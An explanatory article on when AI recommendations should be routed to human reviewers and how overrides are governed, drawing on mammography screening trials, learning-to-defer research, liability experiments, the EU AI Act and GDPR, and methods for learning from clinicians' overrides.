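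Suppose a needless recall costs £200, a missed tumour costs £1,800, and a reading by a radiologist who makes no mistakes costs £10. If *p* is the probability of a tumour, recalling a patient without a reading is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × 200 is less than 10, so the upper cut-off is 95%. Clearing her without a reading is cheaper when *p* × 1,800 is less than 10, so the lower cut-off is about 0.6%. A patient with a 3% chance of a tumour falls between the two and needs a radiologist. A single cut-off of 95% confidence would have let the AI clear her, because the probability that she has no tumour is 97%.

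The two cut-offs move closer together as the cost of a reading rises. At £180 per reading they meet at 10%, the threshold for acting when a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. The AI should then decide every case.

### When reviewers are short of time

So far we have assumed that the organisation can buy as many reviews as it wants. If the reviewer in the first example has time for only 100 cases, they should take the 100 with the lowest confidence, which puts the cut-off between 70% and 85%. Those reviews prevent 36 errors. Another 100 would prevent only 15, but they would still save £1,500 at a cost of £500, so the organisation should pay for more of the reviewer's time.

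Muric and Minton show that when all errors count equally, a reviewer with limited time should take the cases with probabilities nearest 50%. This changes when some errors cost more than others. In the screening example, a reviewer's reading saves the most, £180 on average, for a scan with about a 10% chance of a tumour, compared with £100 at 50%. The AI alone would recall a patient at either 50% or just above 10%, but the recall is much more likely to be needless for the patient just above 10%.

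Some cases also take longer to review than others. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, prove that the best policy sends a case to an expert when the chance that the expert will change the AI's answer exceeds

α + β*c*

Here *c* is the time it takes to review that case, and the constants α (alpha) and β (beta) depend on the organisation's limits. If α is 10% and β is 1% per minute, a five-minute case needs a 15% chance of a change to be reviewed, and a 30-minute case needs 40%. When there is time to spare, β is zero.

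The policy also has to limit the share of reviews that end without a change, which can do harm. An expert who confirms 95 answers out of 100 is still worth having if the other five would have been catastrophic. The theory also treats every change as a correction, but reviewers make some good answers worse. A system that learned to predict overrides might therefore send reviewers cases that they tend to override needlessly. Training it on changes that later proved right would be safer.

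### When the reviewer is unsure too

Low confidence is a poor reason to send a case to someone who will do no better. A blurred scan, for example, may be as hard for the radiologist as for the AI. Suppose the reviewer in the first example, working without the AI's answers, would make these errors on the same 1,000 cases:

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI's errors | Reviewer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
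| 55% | 40 | 18 | 20 |
| 70% | 60 | 18 | 6 |
| 85% | 100 | 15 | 5 |
| 96% | 300 | 12 | 15 |
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 25 |

If the reviewer checks every case where the AI's confidence is below 95%, 48 errors remain. Leaving the 40 hardest cases to the AI reduces that to 46, with 40 fewer reviews. The difference is larger if the reviewer has time for only 100 cases. Reviewing the 100 cases with the lowest confidence leaves 58 errors. Skipping the hardest 40 and reviewing 40 of the cases at 85% confidence instead leaves 52.

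A case should go to the reviewer only if

(AI's chance of error − reviewer's chance of error) × *E* > *R*

The left-hand side is −£5 at 55% confidence, £20 at 70% and £10 at 85%. This calculation serves the same purpose for each kind of case as the break-even error rate does for a whole stream of cases. For the hardest 40 cases, a new scan may be better than either opinion.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer decides without seeing the AI's answer. That may be better for uncertain cases, since radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment became less accurate when they saw the AI's uncertain predictions.

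### Learning to defer

An AI can learn from past cases which new ones to pass to a human reviewer. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed this in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) and called it *learning to defer*. They train the AI to reduce the combined total of its own errors on the cases it decides and the reviewer's errors on the cases it defers. The training can also add a penalty for each deferral to account for the reviewer's time.

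In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a simple way to train an AI to choose which cases a person reviews. They add "defer" to the AI's list of possible answers. They then train it on past cases where both the right answer and the reviewer's answer are known. Each case raises the score of the right answer, and also raises the score of "defer" if the reviewer was right. On a new case, the AI chooses the option with the highest score.

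If 70 of 100 similar past scans showed no tumour and the reviewer was right about 90 of the 100, "no tumour" gets credit 70 times during training and "defer" gets credit 90 times, so the system defers on the next scan of this kind. If 55 of 100 blurred scans showed no tumour and the reviewer was right about only 50, the system answers "no tumour" itself. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training produces the best possible rule, which is to defer whenever the reviewer is more likely to be right than the system.

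Training the AI and the deferral rule together also helps a small model, which can't learn everything, to concentrate on the cases that the reviewer doesn't already handle well. Such a model may do worse when tested alone but better when paired with the reviewer.

The method needs records of the reviewer's unaided answers to every kind of case, including the easy ones, along with the correct answers. Small samples can mislead. A reviewer who was right on 90 of 100 blurred scans might have a true accuracy anywhere from 83% to 94%, so they may not be more accurate than an AI that is right 85% of the time. A hospital could pool the records of several radiologists, but the system would then predict when the average radiologist does better than the AI, which may be wrong for the one on duty.

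### Deferral in breast-cancer screening

Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jim Winkens and colleagues (2023) designed a simpler system for medicine, CoDoC, which can be added to an existing AI. It needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past case. It uses these to learn the range of scores in which clinicians did better than the AI, and defers to clinicians on cases in that range. On stored British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two radiologists with a third to settle disagreements, without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' work by about two thirds. The study calculated these results from decisions clinicians had already made, so they don't show how clinicians would behave if they received only the deferred cases.

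The German screening program tried something similar on real patients, although its radiologists still read every examination. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, close to the 17.6% increase in the actual study. Recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI. In the actual study they were only 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

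Radiologists seldom found cancer when they overrode the "normal" tag. They recalled 1,905 women despite the tag, and 20 of them, about 1%, had cancer. When radiologists accepted an alert and recalled the woman, they found cancer 38% of the time. Counting only recalls and cancers, overriding the tag was worthwhile on average only if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as harmful as a needless recall.

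Reading time further weakens the case for overriding the tag. At the study's average reading times, with two readers per examination, radiologists spent roughly 170 hours on tagged examinations for each cancer they found there, compared with about 2.4 hours for the other examinations.

Eisemann and colleagues put the possible reduction in workload at 56.7%, the share of examinations with the tag. But radiologists read those examinations faster, averaging 39 seconds compared with 67 for the others, so the saving in reading time would be closer to 43%. The study was also not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it for the tagged examinations and switched to other software for the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a randomised trial is more convincing.

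MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to a system in which the number of radiologists depended on an AI risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. About 90% of examinations had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That would mean 110 readings per 100 examinations instead of 200, which is consistent with the 44% reduction in work that *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports.

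*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the plausible range excluded an increase of more than 18%, which was within the trial's 20% limit. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

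Most of that improvement in detection comes from finding more cancers at screening (6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0) rather than from fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the share detected would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. According to the European position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

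MASAI is strong evidence that an AI can decide how many radiologists should read a mammogram, but weak evidence about overrides, because at least one radiologist read every examination and no group relied on the AI alone. The trial also introduced the routing and the detection aid together. Radiologists found more cancers, and the aid probably explains much of the increase, since removing a reader can hardly explain it. AJMC (2026) reports that the lead author, Jessie Gommers, thinks the results may justify using AI to reduce radiologists' workloads but not to replace them.

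### Asking a person about part of a case

An organisation can also divide a single case between the AI and a person. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in peer review, where experts judge whether a scientific paper deserves publication. An AI scores each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and a person judges only a few of those aspects. A statistical model then uses all these scores to predict the reviewers' average rating of the paper.

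Asking a person about an aspect is useful if the AI's scores can't predict the person's judgement and that judgement affects the final rating. In the simplest version of the rule, the value of asking is *b*² × *v*, where *v* is the variance of the part of the human score that the AI's scores don't explain, and *b* is the change in the final rating for each point of that part. Suppose that for the quality of the evidence, *b* is 0.5 and *v* is 4, so the value is 1. Clarity might have a higher *b* of 0.8, but if the AI predicts human scores for clarity well, *v* might be only 0.25, so the value is 0.16. In that case, the person should judge the evidence rather than the clarity.

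A large difference between the AI's ratings and people's is not in itself a reason to ask a person to review a case. If an AI rates every paper's clarity two points too high, subtracting two points from each rating corrects the error.

Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. Ratings predicted from GPT-5-mini's scores and human judgements on three aspects were wrong by an average of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.481 for ratings predicted from human judgements on all ten aspects without AI. The rule selected evidence, originality and significance for every paper. Choosing two or three aspects at random instead made the predictions 0.08 to 0.17 points worse.

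These results are probably too favourable, because a language model extracted the judgements from complete reviews. The reviewers were not asked about single aspects; they had considered the whole paper and given the same ratings that the model then predicted. The researchers therefore also used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' ratings. Three aspects still gave 88.7% to 94.5% of the improvement over AI scores alone that all ten aspects gave.

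The rule never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. A rare problem can still be serious, so Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge certain aspects, regardless of the formula, and review some randomly chosen cases in full. They don't claim the method saves time, since a reviewer still has to read the paper.

### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

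In the reverse arrangement, the person decides every case and the AI gives advice on only some of them. The German alert is a simple version, because it appears only when a radiologist has cleared images that the AI rates as highly suspicious. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) also takes into account whether the expert is likely to accept the advice. Experts spend time considering advice that contradicts their judgement, and that time is wasted if they reject good advice.

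Let *s* be the chance that the expert accepts the advice, and *g* the AI's chance of being right minus the expert's when they disagree. If an error costs *E*, the AI should give the advice only when

*s* × *g* × *E* > cost of considering it

Suppose that considering ten pieces of advice that contradict the expert is as bad as making one error. Each piece must then prevent more than 0.1 errors on average to be worth showing. In a yes-or-no task, if the AI has an 80% chance of being right when the two disagree, the expert has a 20% chance, so *g* is 0.6. If the expert accepts such advice half the time, each piece prevents 0.3 errors on average, which is enough to justify showing it. If the expert accepts it only one time in ten, each piece prevents 0.06 errors, and the AI should withhold it.

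Wolczynski and colleagues tested an AI that advises an expert on only some cases, using data on heart disease, loans and staff turnover. In one example, the expert was right about 90% of men and 60% of women but was 97.5% confident about everyone. An AI that advised on every patient did more harm than good once the researchers counted the expert's time. Although most patients were men, 65% of the selective AI's advice that contradicted the expert was about women, and the expert accepted its advice on women nearly twice as often as its advice on men. In other tests, selective advice helped even though the AI was less accurate than the expert overall.

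All the experts in these tests were simulated. The method also assumes that acceptance depends on how confident the expert and the AI are, not on whether the advice is right, so it could withhold useful advice from an expert who can tell good advice from bad. Suppose the AI is right in half of 100 disagreements, and the expert accepts 80% of the good advice and 20% of the bad. The expert would correct 40 errors and make 10 new ones, but the rule would withhold all of this advice because *g* is zero.

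Another drawback is that stubborn experts get fewer warnings. A doctor may also take a lack of advice as agreement when the system has withheld a correct warning because the doctor would probably have rejected it. Setting *E* high enough for dangerous errors reduces this risk, because even a small chance of acceptance then justifies a warning.

### Where routing fails

Any rule based on confidence will miss the errors that an AI makes confidently. Suppose the AI in the first example is right on only 95% of the 500 cases where it reports 99% confidence. Those cases then contain 25 errors instead of five, more than any other group, and the reviewer sees none of them.

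The organisation can't discover this from the reviewed cases, because their confidence scores are all below the cut-off. Mirrokni and colleagues' method has the same limitation. It keeps review within budget and limits needless reviews, but it can't guarantee a low error rate among unreviewed cases. The organisation can address this by also checking a random sample of confident cases. If it carefully checked 100 of the 500, it would find about five errors instead of the one it expected.

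A cut-off can also stop working when the cases change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that researchers tested on stored mammograms and then ran at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The new cases differed enough from the stored ones that the system needed a new cut-off. If a new scanner made tumours look fainter, for example, the AI's scores would fall and it would clear more patients without a radiologist reading their scans. Radiologists' workload would fall while missed cancers rose. A sudden change in the share of deferred cases is therefore a reason to check the cut-off, even if the change reduces workload.

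Routing also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. If German radiologists stopped reading the tagged examinations, they would detect 15.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations read, up from 6.4. They might then miss fewer cancers, because people find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, but they might also recall more healthy women. Eisemann and colleagues assume in their calculation that radiologists would read the remaining examinations exactly as before. Radiologists who seldom see a normal mammogram might also become worse at recognising one, though there is little direct evidence on this.

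Reviewers who see only hard cases will also look less competent than they are. The reviewer in the earlier example is right on 93% of all cases but on only 84.5% of the 200 below the 95% cut-off. The AI would have been right on only 74.5% of those 200. But a manager who compared the reviewer's 84.5% with the AI's 98% on the 800 cases it handles alone might conclude that the reviewer should be removed. To make a fair comparison, the organisation has to record the reviewer's and the AI's answers to the same cases, including a random sample of easy ones.

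## Rules, incentives and records for overrides

Once a case reaches a reviewer, the organisation can still influence the decision through its rules on who may override the AI, whether they must give a reason, how often they may do it and who is accountable for a bad result. These rules make overriding easier or harder, but they don't make a reviewer better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

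### Who may override, and whether they must say why

Some organisations let any reviewer accept a recommendation but require a supervisor to approve an override, as the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County did for some cases. This makes sense if supervisors are better at judging when the AI is wrong. In the mammography experiment with planted errors, if the AI had erred on 35% of cases, overrides would have been justified for very experienced radiologists but not for inexperienced ones. But seniority is an unreliable guide, since experience did not predict which bail judges were skilled.

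Asking for a reason makes an override more work than an acceptance, and reviewers already have cause to avoid work. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a reviewer who can accept the AI's answer or solve the case alone. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right and *h* the chance that the reviewer is. If a right decision earns the reviewer *G*, a wrong one loses them *L*, and solving the case takes effort worth *c*, the reviewer accepts the AI's answer when

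*a* > *h* − *c* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

With *G* at £6, *L* at £4 and *c* at £1, a reviewer who would be right 90% of the time will accept any AI that is right more than 80% of the time. A form that asks for reasons and adds 50p of effort to each override lowers this cut-off to 75%. Requiring reasons therefore helps where reviewers override too often but does harm where they accept too often. An organisation could even out the effort by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

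The paper proposes paying a bonus for independent decisions. In this example, a £1 bonus would exactly offset the reviewer's effort, but a £2 bonus would lead the reviewer to work alone even when the AI was up to ten percentage points more accurate. The right bonus depends on how much effort each case takes, which the organisation may not know.

Forms also take time. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would get 400 to 600 AI recommendations a week. Filling in a ten-second form for each would take 67 to 100 minutes a week, so they recommend responses that need only one or two clicks.

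### A limited number of overrides

Reviewers can face a limit on overrides even if nobody has set one, because an override often uses up something scarce, such as a hospital bed. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker in a homelessness service who may override a standing rule a fixed number of times. In each period two households need the same place, and the rule gives it to the more vulnerable one. An override gives the place to the other household and is worthwhile if that household would benefit more.

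The caseworker should override when the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving the override for later. With two cases to come and one override, that value is the average gain available on the last case. The invented figures below compare two services where this average is the same:

| | Steady gains | Uneven gains |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from overriding a case | 0 or 10, equally likely | 0 (50% of cases), 2 (45%) or 82 (5%) |
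| Average gain per case | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of using the override on the first case | 50% | 5% |
| Expected total gain with no limit | 10 | 10 |
| Expected total gain with one override | 7.5 | 8.9 |

When gains are uneven, the caseworker passes up a gain of 2 on the first case and waits for a possible 82. The limit also does less harm in this situation, because most of the benefit comes from a few cases. Multiplying every gain by 100 would not change the caseworker's decisions, because the value of waiting would rise by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of cases and overrides, under their assumptions about how gains vary.

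A monthly limit on overrides may lead reviewers to save them by accepting bad recommendations early in the month, then use up the spare ones on minor improvements at the end. On the last case of the month, a reviewer has no reason to save a remaining override, so any gain justifies using it.

In the model, the caseworker knows how much each override will achieve and never makes things worse. Real reviewers sometimes make things worse, so limiting their overrides can be useful. Suppose a reviewer overrides 100 yes-or-no recommendations, and is right on 80% of the 30 they feel surest about and 40% of the other 70. Together, the overrides correct 52 errors and introduce 48, a net gain of 4 correct decisions. If a limit of 30 led the reviewer to keep only the surest overrides, they would correct 24 errors and introduce 6, a net gain of 18. But if the reviewer were right on 80% of all 100, the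 same limit would reduce the net gain from 60 to 18.

Pokharel and colleagues used records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014 to see whether caseworkers ration their discretion in practice. The caseworkers received no AI recommendations. The researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to predict whether caseworkers would normally choose an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. They counted any placement that differed from the prediction as an override, so an override in this study was a departure from the caseworkers' usual practice.

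The exceptions caseworkers made depended partly on which places had recently become free. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker sent the household to a shelter instead were 19% lower with a typical increase in the number of households that had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds were 16% higher with a typical increase in departures from shelters.

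The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. This could be because caseworkers treat overrides as a weekly allowance and use them early, or because households that have waited all weekend have more unusual needs. The caseworkers had no fixed quota, and the study didn't measure whether their overrides helped anyone. It is evidence that scarcity affects discretion, but it doesn't show much about what a formal limit on overriding an AI would do.

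A hard limit on overrides is dangerous where a single error can be catastrophic, because a doctor who had used them all would have to follow advice they knew was wrong. It would be safer to let experts exceed the limit and have a colleague review the extra overrides.

### Blame for following or rejecting an AI

A reviewer may also choose the answer that is easier to defend. The Kentucky bail study suggests that judges get less blame when they follow a recommendation, and experiments with mock jurors have tested whether the same is true of doctors.

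Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, described a woman with ovarian cancer to 2,000 American adults. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or an unusual one five times as large. The doctor either accepted this advice or gave the other dose, and the patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany:

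| Participants | Standard dose advised, accepted | Standard dose advised, rejected | Unusual dose advised, accepted | Unusual dose advised, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

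A doctor who rejected the standard dose gave the unusual one, so the fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same treatment. In 2020, Americans rated each dose 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when the doctor gave it against the AI's advice. In 2023, both differences were 0.42. Tacconelli and colleagues call their 2023 American results a replication, and the pattern is similar, but the effect was about a third as large. The two studies recruited people through different survey companies, so it is hard to say whether attitudes had changed.

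German doctors also judged doctors who rejected standard advice more harshly than those who accepted it. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These results give little support to legal scholars' earlier concern that malpractice law would deter doctors from following unusual AI advice.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people decided whether radiologists were liable for missed abnormalities. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When participants learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong, the share siding with the patient in the case where both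 missed the bleed fell from 50% to about a third.

Blame also depended on whether the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on a later experiment with 282 people, in which the AI always found the bleed and the radiologist always rejected its finding. Almost 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A hospital might therefore ask doctors to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's result for legal protection, although the evidence that this improves their decisions is weak.

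The rule for unequal harms can show how lawsuits affect a radiologist's choices. Suppose a missed bleed is 20 times as harmful to the patient as a needless follow-up. The radiologist should then order the follow-up when the chance of a bleed exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Suppose also that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit, and that losing it is as bad for the radiologist as 40 needless follow-ups. If the chance of losing is 50% when the AI also missed the bleed, the threshold falls to 1 in 41, or 2.4%. If the chance is 75% when the AI flagged the bleed, the threshold falls to 1 in 51, or 2.0%. Most of the defensive medicine in this example comes from the fear of being sued, and the penalty for disagreeing with the AI adds a little more.

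Fear of liability may fade as doctors get used to a system. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service, found that some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with software that read chest X-rays. They soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier images. This was a small interview study, and it reports no case of a radiologist being sued over an override.

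More liability doesn't always reduce reliance on AI. In the theoretical model of *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), insurers pay doctors for using an AI. The doctors rely on it too much when liability is low and too little when it is moderate. When liability is high, the developer responds by making the AI equally accurate for different kinds of patient. This lowers the doctors' legal risk, so they again rely on it too much.

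### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives reviewers a right to override that an employer can't simply remove. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and stop the system. They must also be able, "in any particular situation", to disregard, override or reverse its output. A hard limit on overrides would be difficult to reconcile with that requirement. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the current text.

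For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

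*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override, not that a human be present. It also notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. Member states must adopt a new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, which will make it easier to prove that a defective product caused harm. The paper argues that until late 2027, contracts will mostly determine whether a human safeguard has to be real.

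Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people refuse to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as denying a loan. It makes exceptions when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

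Under EU law, approval by a reviewer who never disagrees with the AI is unlikely to count as human involvement. European regulators' guidance calls for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An organisation whose reviewers accept every recommendation may therefore be breaking the law even though a person approves each case.

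### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Rules like these assume that reviewers can catch an AI's errors. Ben Green disputed that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 policies. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, and that the policies then do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame front-line staff when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight.

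*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint about Article 14 but goes too far in saying there is no evidence that human oversight works. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County noticed faulty scores, and the Wisconsin judge did better than the bail tool. Still, Green is right that such results are too rare to assume in advance.

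Article 14 partly answers this criticism because it requires more than a human signature. Developers must also help reviewers understand the system and resist automation bias. But reviewers who know about automation bias may still be unable to overcome it, and Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch or require anyone to measure that share. An organisation could give a reviewer every power on the list and still get worse decisions than the AI would make alone.

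Human reviewers do more than correct individual errors. Someone who can't tell which of two similar patients is at greater risk may still notice that every risk score has doubled overnight, and stop the system. Reviewers can also hear appeals, which can reveal information that neither they nor the AI had, such as the fact that a debt was paid years ago. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on whoever operates the AI, and that people subject to its decisions need to be able to understand and question them.

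All of this is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. Before relying on reviewers, an agency could have them judge past cases with known answers and measure how often they catch the AI's errors and how often they wrongly change its correct recommendations. If the reviewers fail that test, the agency can still keep a person to hear appeals and stop the system, without claiming that this person makes routine decisions more accurate.

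### Scoring reviewers and finding faults

Good records let an organisation continue testing the system after it is in use. For each case, it should keep the recommendation, the reviewer's decision, any reason given and the outcome. It needs records of acceptances as well as overrides, because when a reviewer misses an error, the case looks like any other acceptance.

Comparing individual reviewers takes more data than managers may expect. If 20 equally good reviewers each correct 60% of the AI's errors in the long run, but each has seen only 20 errors so far, luck alone will typically give the best of them a catch rate of about 80% and the worst about 40%. Retraining the worst would seem to work even if it had no effect, because of regression to the mean. The organisation should adjust scores based on few cases towards the average, and assign cases at random so that nobody gets only the hard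 ones.

Reviewers who lose marks only for wrong overrides will stop overriding, so their scores must also count the AI errors they miss. Appraisals should leave out how often a reviewer agrees with the AI, as the experiment with freelancers suggested.

Override records can show engineers where to look for faults in the AI, even if many of the overrides are wrong. If reviewers override 3% of recommendations at most hospitals and 15% at one, somebody should check that hospital's scanner and data.

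### Learning from clinicians' overrides

Singh and colleagues go further and propose that medical AIs should learn from overrides. They work at Altitude, a company, and developed the idea while running a system for patients with chronic illnesses. Their starting point is that clinicians override for different reasons, which call for different responses:

| Why the clinician overrode | Example | Response |
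|---|---|---|
| They knew something the AI didn't | The patient has not been taking a medicine | Give the AI that information |
| They judged the same facts differently | The patient's potassium is too high for the drug | Change the AI's recommendations |
| They lacked time or staff | Advice has to wait until next week's visit | Leave the case out of training |
| A local rule applied | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Tell the AI about the rule |
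| They lacked skill or confidence | A nurse has never started this drug | Support the clinician |

An AI that treated all five as disagreement could learn to give worse advice. Singh and colleagues illustrate what they call *suppression bias* with a heart-failure drug that guidelines recommend but many clinicians have never prescribed on their own. If 35 of 50 clinicians refer the patient to a cardiologist instead, a simple learning system will rate referral as better and stop recommending the drug.

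Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians who are more capable in the relevant field. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the 35 who override the recommendation each have a capability of 0.2 and the 15 who accept the drug each have 0.9. If each clinician's weight is 0.1 plus their capability, the 35 overrides count for 10.5 and the 15 acceptances for 15, so the drug stays. The full method is more complicated than a vote but uses the same kind of weighting.

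The difficulty is measuring a clinician's capability. The system estimates it partly from how well the AI's current model of good treatment predicts what the clinician does. An excellent doctor who regularly notices things the model misses could therefore get a low score, and the system would ignore the most useful overrides. Singh and colleagues recognise that the method is circular and propose checking the result against patients' outcomes. This check also requires care, because patients whose doctors override the AI may have been sicker to begin with.

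They also warn that experts can share a bias, which the weighting would strengthen. Once the AI stops recommending a treatment, nobody can accept or override that recommendation, so no new evidence appears to correct the mistake. They suggest occasionally bringing back some abandoned recommendations to test them. The proposal has no published results yet, so nobody knows whether it works better than retraining on outcomes alone.

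### Why an override is not a right answer

The simplest approach, which is to treat every final decision as correct and retrain the AI on it, can make a good AI worse. Consider again the reviewer who corrects 60% of the AI's errors and spoils 3% of its correct outputs. For 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the records would contain:

| AI's error rate | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | AI errors the reviewer accepted | Wrong final decisions |
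|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 27 | 40 | 67 |
| 2% | 12 | 29 | 8 | 37 |

When the AI's error rate is 10%, nearly a third of the overrides are wrong, but the final decisions are still better than the AI's own answers, so an AI that learned to copy them could improve. At 2%, about 70% of the overrides are wrong. An AI that copied the final decisions perfectly would then make almost twice as many errors as before, and training only on the overrides would be even worse.

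An AI is more likely to learn reviewers' consistent mistakes than their random ones. If reviewers get three of every 100 similar cases wrong at random, the AI still learns the right answer from the other 97. But the less skilled bail judges were harsher on defendants without a telephone number, and an AI trained on their decisions would learn to be harsher too.

Acceptances can also mislead, because a reviewer may have accepted a recommendation only because the override form took too long, a lawyer might later ask about an override, or they were saving their last one. An organisation that wants to retrain its AI should therefore have independent experts judge a random sample of overrides and acceptances without seeing the AI's answer or the reviewer's. It can then train on the answers the experts confirm and use the remaining overrides to decide which kinds of case to check next.
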